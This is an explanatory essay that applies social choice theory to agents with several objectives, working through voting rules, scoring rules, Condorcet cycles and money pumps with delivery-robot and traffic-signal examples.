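# Choosing an agent's behaviour by social choice among its objectives

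## What does it mean for an agent to combine several objectives?

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes its surroundings and chooses actions. Some agents have a single measure of success, such as the score in a game. Others have several measures that conflict. *Thinking in Trade-Offs* (Röpke, 2026), a doctoral thesis on such agents, uses the example of a traffic signal. A longer green phase shortens the queue on one road but lengthens it on the cross street, and switching too often makes the junction less safe. Each measure ranks the signal's possible actions, and the signal needs a rule for choosing one action based on those rankings.

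Social choice theory studies rules of this sort, usually for groups of people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* defines it as the study of how individual votes, preferences or levels of welfare combine into collective decisions. The definitions and many of the theorems still make sense if the voters are replaced by objectives such as speed, safety and cost, although philosophers disagree about how much the theorems then prove.

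### Three routes for a delivery robot

A delivery robot has to carry a parcel across a small town. Route A follows the main road, which is quick but full of traffic. Route B is a footpath over a hill, where the robot meets hardly anyone but drains its battery on the climb. Route C is a long, flat towpath, popular with cyclists. The figures below are fictional, and lower is better in every column.

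| Route | Minutes | Close calls per 1,000 trips | Watt-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 6 | 60 |
| B | 12 | 1 | 90 |
| C | 20 | 3 | 40 |

Speed therefore ranks the routes A, B, C. Safety ranks them B, C, A, and energy use ranks them C, A, B.

An objective is a standard by which an agent ranks or scores its options. Here the robot's objectives are speed, safety and energy use, and its options are routes. The profile is the full list of rankings or scores, one line for each objective, with any weights. A weight is a number that sets how much an objective counts. Suppose safety has weight 3 and the other two have weight 1 each, and the robot compares routes two at a time, preferring the one favoured by objectives with more total weight. Safety then outweighs the other two combined, so speed and energy use matter only when two routes are equally safe.

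An aggregation rule turns a profile into one ranking or one chosen option. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats such a rule as a table that lists a result for every possible profile, so two sets of instructions that always give the same answers count as the same rule. If three voters each vote for one of two options and the result can be a tie, there are 8 profiles with 3 possible results each, which makes 3⁸ or 6,561 possible rules. For three objectives that each rank three routes without ties, there are 216 profiles, and the number of ways to assign a route to every profile has 104 digits. Nearly all of these rules are useless, so theorists state conditions that a sensible rule should meet and work out which rules, if any, meet them.

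How much a rule can do depends on what the profile contains. Ordinal information is only the order, such as A before B before C. Cardinal information consists of scores whose differences are meaningful. In the table, B takes 2 minutes longer than A and C takes 8 minutes longer than B, so the second gap is four times the first, and converting the minutes to seconds would not change that ratio. The ranking alone would be the same if the three routes took 10, 19 and 20 minutes. Grades such as "good", "acceptable" and "terrible" lie in between. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* (2014) points out, they convey more than an order, since "good against terrible" differs from "good against acceptable", but they do not show how large either gap is.

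The robot can sometimes rule out a route without using weights or gaps. Suppose the town has a fourth route, D, which takes 14 minutes and matches B on close calls and energy. B is at least as good as D on every objective and better on one, so B Pareto-dominates D, and the robot can rule out D. It can't rule out A, B or C this way, because each comes first on some objective. Counting how many objectives favour one route over another doesn't settle the choice either, because two of the three favour A over B, two favour B over C, and two favour C over A.

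### Decisions that follow one another

So far the robot has made one decision, but a real robot decides again at every junction, and the world changes in between. The usual model for such a sequence of decisions is the Markov decision process. A state is everything the model takes into account about the present moment, such as the robot's junction, its battery charge and whether the level crossing is closed. An action is a move the robot can make in that state. The transition function gives the probability of each next state. For example, turning on to the main road might lead to the next junction with probability 0.9 and into a traffic jam with probability 0.1. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action, not on how the robot got there.

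After each action the agent receives a reward, which in the ordinary model is one number. A reward is multiplied by the discount factor, γ, for each step of delay. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 10 counts as 10 now, 9 one step later and 8.1 the step after that. The return is the sum of the discounted rewards, R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + … A policy is a rule that says which action to take in each state, possibly at random. The Q-value of an action is the return the agent can expect if it takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards.

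Röpke works this out for the traffic signal. Ten cars wait on the north-south road and four on the east-west road. At each step the signal loses one point per waiting car, the green light clears its road, and then one new car arrives on each road. The policy gives green to the longer queue. Under this policy, the total number of waiting cars is 14, 6, 3, and then stays at 3, so the return with γ = 0.9 is −43.7. If the signal first gives green to the shorter queue and then follows the policy, the totals are 14, 12, 3, 3 and the return is −49.1. These returns are the Q-values of the two actions, and the wrong first action's is 5.4 points lower.

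The version with several objectives changes only the reward, which becomes a list of numbers, one for each objective. *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2021) describes this as the crucial difference from the ordinary case. *Addressing the issue of stochastic environments and local decision-making* (2022) gives the example of a traveller who wants a trip to be fast, cheap, comfortable and reliable. In the notation of *It's a matter of timescale* (2026), the reward for action *a* in state *s* is a vector **r**(*s*, *a*) with *m* entries. The return **G** = Σ γᵗ**R**ₜ and the value of a policy, **v**(*s*), are then also vectors with *m* entries, where the value is the average return the policy earns from state *s*. For the robot, the reward for each stretch of road consists of the minutes, the expected close calls and the watt-hours, each with a minus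 sign. Without discounting, Route A comes to (−10, −0.006, −60) and Route B to (−12, −0.001, −90).

With a single reward, any two policies can be compared because each has a single number as its value. With several objectives, each policy has a list of numbers, and lists have no such order, as Vamplew, Foale and colleagues (2024) explain in *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*. The usual remedy is a utility function, which maps each list to one number. In social choice terms, this is an aggregation rule that uses cardinal information. If the function is a weighted sum, the problem becomes an ordinary Markov decision process with one reward. For other functions it generally does not, and the agent has to apply the function to the accumulated return rather than to the reward at each step. *A Survey of Multi-Objective Sequential Decision-Making* (2014) criticized the literature for rarely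 making clear which problems cannot be reduced to one objective.

### Actions, plans and policies

What the robot's objectives rank can be the next action, a fixed sequence of actions, or a policy.

Suppose Routes A and B both begin with a left turn out of the depot and Route C with a right turn. Speed favours left because it leads to A, while safety favours left because it leads to B, so the two objectives will disagree at the next junction. A ranking of next actions therefore depends on what the robot is assumed to do afterwards. This is why a Q-value is defined relative to a policy, and with three objectives it is not obvious which objective's preferred policy to use.

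A plan is a fixed sequence of turns, such as "Route A", so it has no instruction for a day when the level crossing is closed. A policy does, because it covers every state, but the number of possible policies is large. A town with ten junctions and three possible turns at each has 3¹⁰, or 59,049, policies even if the robot never acts at random, which is too many to rank by hand.

A policy's scores can also depend on chance. Suppose one policy always delivers in 18 minutes, while another delivers in 10 minutes half the time and 26 minutes the other half, so both average 18. Suppose also that a delivery is worth 1 if it arrives within 20 minutes and 0 otherwise. Valuing the average delivery time gives 1 for both policies. Valuing each delivery first and then averaging gives 1 for the steady policy and 0.5 for the erratic one. Röpke reports that the field calls the first calculation "scalarised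 expected returns" and the second "expected scalarised returns". They can disagree whenever the utility function is not a weighted sum.

Random choice can change which options are worth keeping. Röpke considers a signal setting with a delay of 9 minutes and a safety score of 7.5. No other single setting dominates it, but a coin toss between a setting with 10 minutes and a score of 9 and another with 8 minutes and a score of 7 dominates it on average, with a delay of 9 minutes and a score of 8.

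### How objectives differ from voters

An agent usually has a handful of objectives, while an electorate may have millions of members. Vamplew and colleagues report that most work on learning with several rewards considers between two and four, and that most of the algorithms are efficient only for small numbers of rewards. One exception they describe is a method that tunes a language model to trade off 19 objectives.

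Objectives may also carry unequal weights. Voting theorists often require anonymity, the condition that the result stays the same when two voters swap ballots. This is a matter of fairness when the voters are citizens, but a designer who gives energy use half the weight of safety wrongs nobody. Finding the right weights can be hard, and they may change with circumstances. Röpke's traffic signal, for example, might give priority to long queues at rush hour and to low emissions at night.

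Kenneth Arrow, the economist whose work dominates the field, confined his voters to rankings because he saw no sense in adding one person's utility, "a psychic magnitude in his mind", to another's. A clock measures the robot's minutes and a meter measures its watt-hours, so we can tell how far apart two options are on each objective as well as which is better. This removes only part of Arrow's worry, because the measurements don't show how many watt-hours a minute is worth.

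Voters sometimes misreport their preferences to get a better result. When critics raised this against Jean-Charles de Borda's voting method, he is said to have replied that he had meant it for honest people. A clock used to compare routes has no stake in which one wins, so it does not misreport times to influence the choice. People or training can still distort the scores, for instance when an engineer in charge of punctuality overstates how much delay matters, or when training rewards the part of a system that scores speed whenever its preferred option is chosen. In the 1980s, the philosopher Susan Hurley made the related point that a person can come to rank the same options differently, whereas a criterion ranks them in only one way. Her point bears directly on whether Arrow's theorem applies to a single agent.

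These differences shrink when the agent serves several people. The textbook *Artificial Intelligence* describes a purchasing agent that must book one holiday for Alice, Bob and Cory, whose preferences among three destinations form the same pattern as the robot's three rankings. It suggests that the agent may do better to tell them that their wishes cannot be reconciled than to announce a group preference with undesirable properties. This is sensible advice when there are people who can discuss the conflict, but no such discussion is possible between objectives like speed and energy use, and the robot must still move the parcel.

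Vamplew and colleagues distinguish the two cases and then show how to combine them. Speed, safety and energy use might each be one entry in the reward, while the café that sends the parcel, the residents along the towpath and the company that owns the robot each have their own utility function over those entries. A further function then combines the three utilities. In 2024 the group knew of no learning agent that did both. The second stage of such a design involves real voters, who have claims to equal treatment and reasons to exaggerate.

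### Where the idea came from

Ramon Llull wrote about election methods in the thirteenth century and Nicholas of Cusa in the fifteenth, before the mathematics of voting is usually said to begin. Historians' summaries differ on what Llull proposed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice credits him with majority voting between pairs of options, while its entry on Arrow's theorem credits him with an early form of Borda's method. Borda published that method, which awards points by position in each ranking, in 1781. Four years later the Marquis de Condorcet, who favoured pairwise majority voting, showed that majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. Charles Dodgson (Lewis Carroll) rediscovered some of this in the nineteenth century, and the economist Duncan Black brought it to modern readers in the twentieth.

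All of them examined particular voting methods. In 1951 Arrow instead listed conditions and asked which methods satisfy them. He proved that with three or more options, no method satisfies all of a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. In 1970 Amartya Sen extended the framework to cardinal information.

Researchers began treating criteria as voters early on. Experimenters had found that people who compare options two at a time often have circular preferences, and in 1954 Kenneth May proposed that this happens because each person prefers whichever option is better on more criteria. Arrow and Hervé Raynaud applied the social choice framework to industrial decisions in 1986. Multi-criteria decision analysis, which helps people choose when several criteria matter, developed alongside this work and relied heavily on utility functions. Ralph Keeney and Eric Wood used them in 1977 to weigh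 economic, environmental and social aims in managing water resources.

In the 1990s Julio Rosenblatt, at Carnegie Mellon University, built a robot navigation system in which separate modules, one for avoiding obstacles and another for following the road, voted on steering commands. Research on learning with several rewards goes back at least to a 1998 paper by Zoltán Gábor and colleagues, and has mostly used tools from decision analysis. Vamplew and colleagues mention voting only as a way for stakeholders to choose one policy from a set that the agent has already learned.

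## Which rules can an agent use, and when do they choose different options?

Sensible aggregation rules often choose different options from the same profile. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues, 2024) shows this with an example in which 23 voters rank three options. The paper is about combining many people's judgements of AI systems, but each of the five rankings in the example can also represent an objective, weighted by the number of voters who gave that ranking. Three of the rankings happen to match those of the delivery robot's speed, safety and energy use. The table assigns the other two to invented objectives, ease of navigation and tyre wear.

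| Objective | Weight | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 4 | A, B, C |
| Ease of navigation | 4 | A, C, B |
| Safety | 9 | B, C, A |
| Energy use | 4 | C, A, B |
| Tyre wear | 2 | C, B, A |

### Rules that use only the order

Under plurality, each objective gives its whole weight to the option it ranks first, and the option with the highest total wins. Route A gets 4 + 4 = 8, B gets 9 and C gets 4 + 2 = 6, so the robot takes B, the footpath over the hill. The rule uses only each objective's first choice. But the heaviest objective can decide the outcome alone when the others disagree about their favourites, as safety does here with well under half of the total weight.

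Plurality can even pick an option that loses every one-to-one comparison. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Voting Methods* gives a case with 21 voters in which A has 8 first places, B has 7 and C has 6. A wins, although the other 13 voters all rank it last. Adding a near-copy of an option can also split its support. *Split Cycle* (Holliday and Pacuit, 2020) uses the example of the 2000 presidential election in Florida, where George W. Bush beat Al Gore by 537 votes and Ralph Nader took 97,488. Without Nader, enough of his voters would probably have chosen Gore to change the result. A robot's route planner could split support by accident if it listed the main road twice, once for each side of the street. One side might be better for speed and the other for ease of navigation. The main road's total of 8 would then split into two totals of 4, and it would drop from second place to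 last.

Approval lets each objective mark as many options as it finds acceptable, and the option with the most approving weight wins. The rankings in the table above don't determine these marks, so the rule also needs a cut-off for each objective, such as "under 15 minutes". A cut-off is often easier to state for a machine than for a voter. If every objective approves only its favourite, B wins, as under plurality. If every objective approves its top two, C wins with 19 against 15 for B and 12 for A. If energy use approves C and A while the others approve only their favourites, A wins with 12. The rule tends to pick an option that most objectives find acceptable, but it ignores all differences on the same side of a cut-off. It can also choose an option that loses every one-to-one comparison.

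The Borda count uses the whole of each ranking. With three options, a first place earns 2 points, a second place 1 and a last place 0, each multiplied by the objective's weight:

- A: 8 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 20
- B: 9 × 2 + 6 × 1 = 24
- C: 6 × 2 + 13 × 1 = 25

So the robot takes C, the towpath, even though it had the fewest first places. Only speed, with a weight of 4, ranks C last, while objectives with a total weight of 8 rank B last and objectives with a total weight of 11 rank A last. Borda tends to favour such compromises by treating the step from first to second as equal to the step from second to third for every objective, although a ranking doesn't record the size of either step.

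The points also depend on which other options are on the list. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with seven voters and four options. When all seven voters rank the fourth option, X, last, the Borda scores are 15 for A, 14 for B and 13 for C. Four of the voters then move X above one or two of the others but keep A, B and C in the same order. The scores become 11 for A, 12 for B and 13 for C, which reverses the order of the three, though X still comes last.

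Instant runoff removes the option with the least first-place weight, recounts, and repeats until one option has more than half of the total. C has the least, 6, so it is removed first. Energy use ranks A next, so its weight of 4 goes to A, and tyre wear's weight of 2 goes to B. A now has 12 and B has 11, so the robot takes A, the main road, which safety ranks last.

This rule needs full rankings but counts only the top remaining option in each ranking in each round, so it can eliminate a good compromise early. Holliday and Pacuit describe a simplified version of the 2009 mayoral election in Burlington, Vermont. Out of 100 voters, 37 put the Republican first, 34 the Progressive and 29 the Democrat. The Democrat would have beaten the Progressive by 66 to 34 and the Republican by 63 to 37, but had the fewest first places and was eliminated in the first round. The Progressive then won.

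Instant runoff also violates monotonicity, the condition that a winning option never loses because an objective ranks it higher. Suppose four objectives with weights 6, 5, 4 and 2 rank the options ABC, CAB, BCA and BAC, respectively. C has the least first-place weight, so it is eliminated and its weight of 5 passes to A, which beats B by 11 to 6. If an engineer then improves A so that the objective with weight 2 ranks it first instead of second, B has the least first-place weight and is eliminated. Its weight of 4 passes to C, which beats A by 9 to 8, so the improvement to A makes the agent choose C instead.

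Ranked pairs, which Nicolaus Tideman proposed in 1987, starts from pairwise majorities and calls the difference in weight between the two sides the margin.

| Preferred option | Weight for and against | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| C over A | 15 to 8 | 7 |
| B over C | 13 to 10 | 3 |
| A over B | 12 to 11 | 1 |

The three results form a cycle. Ranked pairs accepts results from the largest margin to the smallest, skipping any that would complete a cycle with those already accepted. Here it accepts C over A, then B over C, and skips A over B. This leaves the ranking B, C, A, so the robot takes the footpath. Plurality also chose B, but it ranked C last instead of A.

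Ranked pairs always chooses the Condorcet winner, an option that beats every other one-to-one, if there is one. Plurality, Borda and instant runoff can all miss it. Ranked pairs also prevents near-copies of an option from splitting its support. But Holliday and Pacuit point out that it violates positive involvement, the condition that adding a voter who ranks the current winner first should not make that option lose. With more than three routes, adding a sixth objective that ranks the robot's present route first could therefore make the robot switch to another. Holliday and Pacuit's own rule, Split Cycle, finds the smallest margin in every cycle and discards all those results together. It satisfies positive involvement and chooses B from the 23 votes, but with four or more options it sometimes leaves several winners, and the agent then needs a tie-breaker.

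Plurality, instant runoff and ranked pairs always choose the favourite of an objective that holds more than half of the total weight, as safety did with weights of 3, 1 and 1. Borda can choose a different option. For example, if an objective with weight 3 ranks the options ABC and another with weight 2 ranks them BCA, B wins by 7 points to A's 6.

In the robot's case, closing the towpath changes the winner from B to A under both plurality and ranked pairs. Closing the main road changes it from C to B under Borda, and closing the footpath changes it from A to C under instant runoff. All four rules therefore violate independence of irrelevant alternatives, because each closure removes a route that the robot wouldn't have taken anyway. Approval satisfies it as long as the cut-offs are fixed amounts, since closing one route then doesn't change the other routes' totals.

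### Rules that use scores

Suppose an agent has two objectives, each scored from 0 to 10 (higher is better), and three plans that score (10, 0), (4, 4) and (0, 10). Assume for now that a point on one scale is worth as much as a point on the other.

A weighted sum multiplies each score by its objective's weight and adds the results. If the first objective has weight *w* and the second has 1 − *w*, the plans score 10*w*, 4 and 10(1 − *w*). One of the weights is always at least ½, so one of the lopsided plans scores at least 5 and the balanced plan never wins. Max-min chooses the plan whose worst score is highest. The Nash product multiplies each plan's scores and chooses the plan with the highest result. Both choose the balanced plan.

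| Rule | (10, 0) | (4, 4) | (0, 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum, *w* = 0.5 | 5 | 4 | 5 |
| Weighted sum, *w* = 0.7 | 7 | 4 | 3 |
| Max-min | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Nash product | 0 | 16 | 0 |

A plot of the plans shows why, with the first objective on the horizontal axis and the second on the vertical. For any choice of weights, all points with the same weighted sum lie on a straight line, and the weights set its slope. Maximising the sum means sliding that line away from the origin, without changing its slope, until it reaches the last plan. The segment from (10, 0) to (0, 10) passes through (5, 5), so (4, 4) lies on the origin's side of it. Whatever its slope, the line therefore passes (4, 4) before it reaches at least one of the end points. If the balanced plan scored (6, 6) instead, it would lie beyond the segment and have the highest weighted sum for any *w* between 0.4 and 0.6.

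Under max-min, points of equal value form an L with its corner on the diagonal. The L through (4, 4) runs straight up and straight to the right from that point, and both lopsided plans lie outside it. Under the Nash product, points of equal value form a curve that approaches the two axes without touching them. Both lopsided plans lie on an axis, so their product is zero and they fall below the curve through (4, 4).

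Max-min and the Nash product choose different options when a small loss to one objective brings a large gain for another. Between (4, 4) and (3, 12), max-min chooses (4, 4) because its lowest score is higher, while the Nash product chooses (3, 12) because 3 × 12 = 36 is more than 4 × 4 = 16. Max-min protects the worst-served objective however much the others lose. It also ranks (4, 4) and (4, 9) equally, so without a tie-breaker it can choose a Pareto-dominated plan. The Nash product is a compromise that strongly protects an objective only when its score is close to zero. A weighted sum gives an objective no protection beyond its weight, so one objective can dominate.

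The three rules need different information. A weighted sum needs differences in score to be comparable across objectives. Max-min needs the levels to be comparable, because its choice depends on whether a 4 for speed is worse than a 5 for safety. The Nash product doesn't need a common unit, because doubling every score on one objective doubles every product and leaves the choice the same. Vamplew and colleagues report that others have recommended it to designers of learning agents for this reason. But it needs non-negative scores and a meaningful zero. Adding 10 to every score in the example changes the products to 200, 196 and 200, so the balanced plan loses. The robot's returns are all negative, so its designer would first have to decide what counts as zero for each objective.

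Vamplew and colleagues also describe the generalised Gini function, a rule that can range from the plain sum to max-min depending on its weights. It sorts a plan's scores from lowest to highest and gives the largest weight to the lowest score, whichever objective it belongs to. The designer can therefore set how much the rule protects the worst-served objective. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, the lopsided plans score 3 and the balanced plan wins with 4. With 0.55 and 0.45, the lopsided plans win with 4.5.

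When the scores are fixed, all of these rules rank two plans the same way regardless of any third plan, so they avoid the robot's problem with closed routes.

### Tossing a coin between the extremes

One objection to the example is that, as with Röpke's signal settings, a coin toss between the extremes does better on average. It earns (5, 5), while the balanced plan earns only (4, 4). If the agent is allowed to choose by chance, the balanced plan is a bad one, and using the weighted sum correctly excludes it.

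The objection holds quite generally for average returns. *How to Find the Exact Pareto Front for Multi-Objective MDPs?* (2024) proves that in a Markov decision process with finitely many states and actions, the average returns of all policies form a solid shape with flat faces and no dents, and that policies that never act at random can reach every corner. *Traversing Pareto Optimal Policies* (2024) uses the lack of dents to show that every undominated policy maximises some weighted sum. On this view, weighted sums miss undominated policies only when the agent must not randomise.

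Still, the balanced policy isn't easy to find. At equal weights, the coin toss and both lopsided plans all score 5, so an agent that maximises the sum has no reason to choose the coin toss. At any other weights, one of the lopsided plans scores highest. The averages also hide what happens on each occasion. If the two numbers measure how well two patients do, the coin toss leaves one of them with nothing every time. Under max-min, the coin toss scores 5 if the rule is applied to its average scores but 0 if it is applied to each outcome separately, while the balanced plan scores 4. The case for a rule other than the weighted sum is therefore much stronger when the outcome on each occasion matters.

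When the averages do matter, an agent can use weighted sums to compute max-min. It finds the largest available weighted sum for each *w*, then chooses the *w* that makes this maximum lowest. In the example, the maximum is the larger of 10*w* and 10(1 − *w*). It is lowest at *w* = ½, where it equals 5, which is also the coin toss's average on each objective. *The Max-Min Formulation of Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that this maximum is a convex (bowl-shaped) function of the weights, so a search that keeps going downhill cannot get stuck above the lowest value.

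Experiments have mostly agreed with the geometry. In *Pareto Multi-Task Learning* (2019), 100 runs of the weighted sum on an artificial problem with an inward-curving frontier found only extreme solutions. *Limitations of Scalarisation in MORL* (2025) used a version of Deep Sea Treasure, a standard test in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time it takes to reach it. The weighted sum again did badly on the inward-curving part of the frontier. The Chebyshev rule did better, but it still missed part of the frontier and lost some solutions it had found earlier in training. As *Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning Based on Decomposition* (2023) defines it, this rule chooses the option whose largest weighted shortfall from a chosen ideal point is smallest. With an ideal point of (10, 10) and equal weights, the largest shortfalls of the three plans are 10, 6 and 10,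 so the rule chooses the second plan, as max-min does.

A rule that can reach a balanced option in theory may fail in training. *GraphAllocBench* (2026) found a smoothed Chebyshev rule more robust than weighted sums, but still limited where the frontier both curves inwards and has gaps. *Preference Conditioned Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tried one rule that favours the worst-served objective and another based on a product. It says both could potentially reach inward-curving regions, but reports that both failed in practice. According to *Learning Pareto Set for Multi-Objective Continuous Robot Control* (2024), part of the difficulty is that standard learning methods rely on adding up rewards step by step, which doesn't work with non-linear rules.

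### Strict priority, with and without a threshold

Strict priority, or lexicographic ordering, ranks the objectives by importance. The agent compares options on the most important objective and uses the next one only to break a tie. If safety comes first in the 23-vote profile, the robot takes B, and the remaining 14 units of weight make no difference. The rule needs only rankings and an order of importance. But it doesn't limit the power of a single objective, and since measured quantities almost never tie exactly, the lower objectives rarely matter. For example, if safety comes first, the robot chooses a route with 1.00 close calls per thousand trips over one with 1.01, even if the safer route takes an hour longer.

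A "good enough" threshold makes the priority order less strict. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) caps the score on every objective except the last at a threshold, then compares options in order of priority as before. Scores above a threshold count as equal, so lower-priority objectives affect the choice more often.

In the robot's original figures, routes A, B and C have 6, 1 and 3 close calls per thousand trips. If the order is safety, energy use, speed, strict priority chooses B. If 3 close calls are good enough, B and C tie on safety, and the robot takes C, which uses less energy. If 6 are good enough and speed comes second, all three routes tie on safety, and the robot takes A, the fastest. Thresholds can also select the balanced plan, (4, 4), which no weighted sum would choose. If the first objective has priority and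 a score of 4 is enough, (4, 4) ties with (10, 0) on that objective and wins on the second.

Tercan and Prabhu argue that thresholds are also easier to write down than weights for objectives such as money, time and carbon emissions. A safety officer can check "at most 3 close calls" but can hardly check a weight of 0.37. However, even a tiny shortfall below the threshold outweighs any gain on the other objective. With the threshold at 4, a plan that scores (3.9, 100) loses to one that scores (4, 0). And because the rule ignores any amount above the threshold, it treats (10, 4) and (4, 4) as equal, although the first dominates the second.

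Some designers instead use slack, which sets the limit relative to the best available option. Tercan and Prabhu contrast "I need to get there in 30 minutes", a threshold, with "at most 20% slower than the fastest I could". For the robot, the 30-minute threshold allows all three routes. The fastest route takes 10 minutes, so the slack limit is 12 minutes, which allows only A and B. If the town closed the main road, the slack limit would rise to 14.4 minutes, while the threshold would stay at 30.

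Both versions are harder to use when the agent decides step by step. A robot that reaches a junction after 25 of its 30 minutes should choose differently from one that reaches it after 5, but the usual methods learn a single value for each action at that junction. Tercan and Prabhu report that thresholded versions of Q-learning, a standard trial-and-error learning method, perform poorly in most cases because the value being learned depends on more than the current state.

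## Why can combined preferences run in a circle, and what does the agent then do?

If the delivery robot's three objectives have equal weight, it has no overall favourite among its three routes. Speed ranks them A, B, C, safety ranks them B, C, A, and energy use ranks them C, A, B. Comparing the routes in pairs gives these results:

| Pair | For the first route | For the second route | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
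| A or B | Speed, energy use | Safety | A |
| B or C | Speed, safety | Energy use | B |
| C or A | Safety, energy use | Speed | C |

The majority preferences therefore form a Condorcet cycle, with A over B, B over C and C over A. Whichever route the robot picks, another route ranks higher on two of its three objectives.

Each objective gives a consistent ranking of A, B and C. From best to worst, the order is A, B, C for speed; B, C, A for safety; and C, A, B for energy use. A therefore beats B on speed and energy use, B beats C on speed and safety, and C beats A on safety and energy use. No consistent ranking could include all three of these majority preferences, but they can occur together because a different pair of objectives forms the majority each time.

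Unequal weights break this cycle only if one objective has at least half of the total weight. With weights of 4 for speed, 3 for safety and 2 for energy use, A still beats B by 6 to 3, B beats C by 7 to 2, and C beats A by 5 to 4.

Of the 216 ways in which three objectives can rank three routes, 12 (about 5.6%) produce a cycle. Cycles quickly become more common as options are added. In simulations with 25 voters who rank at random, their frequency rises from 8.4% with three options to 47.5% with ten. Cycles are much rarer in real elections, and a database of 189 ranked-ballot elections in the United States from 2004 to 2022 contains only one cycle. Neither the simulations nor the elections are a good guide to how often an agent will face a cycle, because an agent has few objectives, and these are often separate because they conflict.

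Two criteria are enough for a cycle if small differences are ignored. *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson 2022) describes a coffee drinker with a sweet tooth who can't taste the difference between one lump of sugar and two, or between two and three, but can taste the difference between one and three. When two cups taste the same, the drinker prefers the one with less sugar. The drinker therefore prefers one lump to two, two to three, and, for the sweeter taste, three to one. A robot that ignored differences of under three minutes between any two routes could also end up with cyclic preferences.

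### What the agent does

Suppose the robot plans to take route B and checks whether a majority of its objectives prefers another. A beats B, so it switches to A. It checks again and switches to C, which beats A, and then back to B, which beats C. If nothing stops the checking, the robot never leaves the depot. *On the likelihood of cyclic comparisons* (Rubinstein and Segal, 2012) describes the general problem as indecisiveness, in which cycles paralyse a decision-maker who has more than two options.

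Comparing the routes in a fixed order lets the robot settle on one. If it compares A with B and then the winner with C, A wins the first comparison and C wins the second. If it starts with B and C, it ends up taking A, and if it starts with C and A, it takes B. The route that enters last always wins, so the order of routes in a map file can decide where the robot drives. Someone could also manipulate the result by choosing the order.

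A fixed order can even select a Pareto-dominated route. Suppose the robot starts with B and then considers A, C and finally D, the 14-minute route that otherwise matches B. A beats B, and C beats A. D then beats C because it is quicker and safer. The robot takes D, although B is two minutes quicker and just as good on safety and energy use.

### The money pump

That sequence is also a money pump, a series of trades in which an agent pays for something it could have kept for free, though the robot loses minutes rather than money. Gustafsson illustrates the idea with an academic who can have a full professorship at $5,000, an associate professorship at $5,500 or an assistant professorship at $6,000. The academic prefers the higher rank when the difference in pay is small and the higher pay when it is large, so the preferences form a cycle. If a dean charges $20 for each swap, after three swaps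 the academic has the original offer again and is $60 poorer. According to the money-pump argument, such preferences are irrational.

A far-sighted agent would refuse some of the trades. Suppose a dispatcher assigns the robot Route B and announces that it will offer to swap B for A, then A for C, then C for D. Working backwards, the robot sees that if it held C, it would swap it for D, so accepting C means ending up with D. The majority prefers A to D, because A is quicker and uses less energy, so the robot would keep A rather than accept C. The first offer is therefore a choice between B and A. The robot takes A and refuses the swap for C.

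Gustafsson accepts that foresight defeats the standard argument, but he reorders the offers so that the payment comes first. In the robot's case, the dispatcher offers to replace B with D, then with C, then with A, stopping as soon as the robot accepts. The robot knows that it would accept A at the end, so the offer of C is a choice between C and A, and C wins. That makes the offer of D a choice between D and C, and D wins. Foresight therefore leads the robot to accept D immediately and take a loss, although it could have kept B by refusing all three offers.

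The argument assumes that what an agent should choose depends only on what it can still reach. An engineer could drop this assumption by making the robot remember every route it has given up and refuse any route that a remembered one dominates. The robot would then never swap B for D, directly or by way of A and C. But two robots with the same objectives and the same remaining options could then behave differently because of routes that neither can still take. Gustafsson defends the assumption against proposals of this kind.

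The loss occurs only if the offers arrive in a particular order, whether or not cyclic preferences are irrational. A robot that chooses once from a fixed list faces little risk, but the risk is greater for one that replans whenever a road opens or closes, even if nobody is trying to exploit it.

### Experiments on single decision-makers

In *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, May (1954) saw circular preferences as a problem for utility theory, which gives each option a single number, because numbers can't be ranked in a circle. He thought such preferences arise because people prefer whichever option is better on most criteria.

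May tested the idea on 62 college students, who chose between hypothetical marriage partners x, y and z (Moscati, 2004, *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*). From highest to lowest, the partners ranked x, y, z in intelligence; y, z, x in beauty; and z, x, y in wealth, the same pattern as the robot's three rankings. May showed the partners in pairs, at different times, and did not allow ties. Seventeen of the 62 students (27%) chose x over y, y over z and z over x, the same circle that majority rule over the three criteria produces.

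The 27% alone is weak evidence, since students who tossed a coin for each pair would produce cycles a quarter of the time. But only half of those cycles would run in the direction May predicted, which is about 8, and he found 17. The other 45 students chose consistently, so most of them probably did not count criteria this way.

Two other experiments from the 1950s found less evidence of real cycles. Andreas Papandreou had 18 students choose between bundles of tickets, such as three basketball games and one concert against two of each. Moscati reports that at least 704 of Papandreou's 810 tests fit a version of consistency that allows for chance variation. However, each comparison involved only two kinds of ticket, so no option could win on two criteria out of three. Arnold Rose asked 74 students which of two crimes was more serious, for every pair from a list of 13. He recorded 341 circular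 patterns, but over 90% of them did not recur when he repeated the test two months later. Rose blamed carelessness and near-ties, though carelessness doesn't easily explain why all of May's cycles ran the same way.

*Transitive Mate Preferences* revisited May's subject by studying repeated choices between potential romantic partners. Four models that require consistent (transitive) preferences fitted the choices better overall than four that allow cycles.

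Preferences can also run in a circle because of chance, rather than May's criteria. Suppose lottery X pays $2, $4 or $9 with equal probability, Y pays $1, $6 or $8, and Z pays $3, $5 or $7. All three pay $5 on average. Of the nine equally likely pairs of prizes, X pays more than Y in five, Y pays more than Z in five, and Z pays more than X in five. Someone who always chooses the lottery more likely to pay more will therefore choose X over Y, Y over Z, and Z over X. Butler and Blavatskyy (2019), in *The voting paradox … with a single voter?*, treat this as Condorcet's paradox inside one person and conclude that cyclic choices can be justified.

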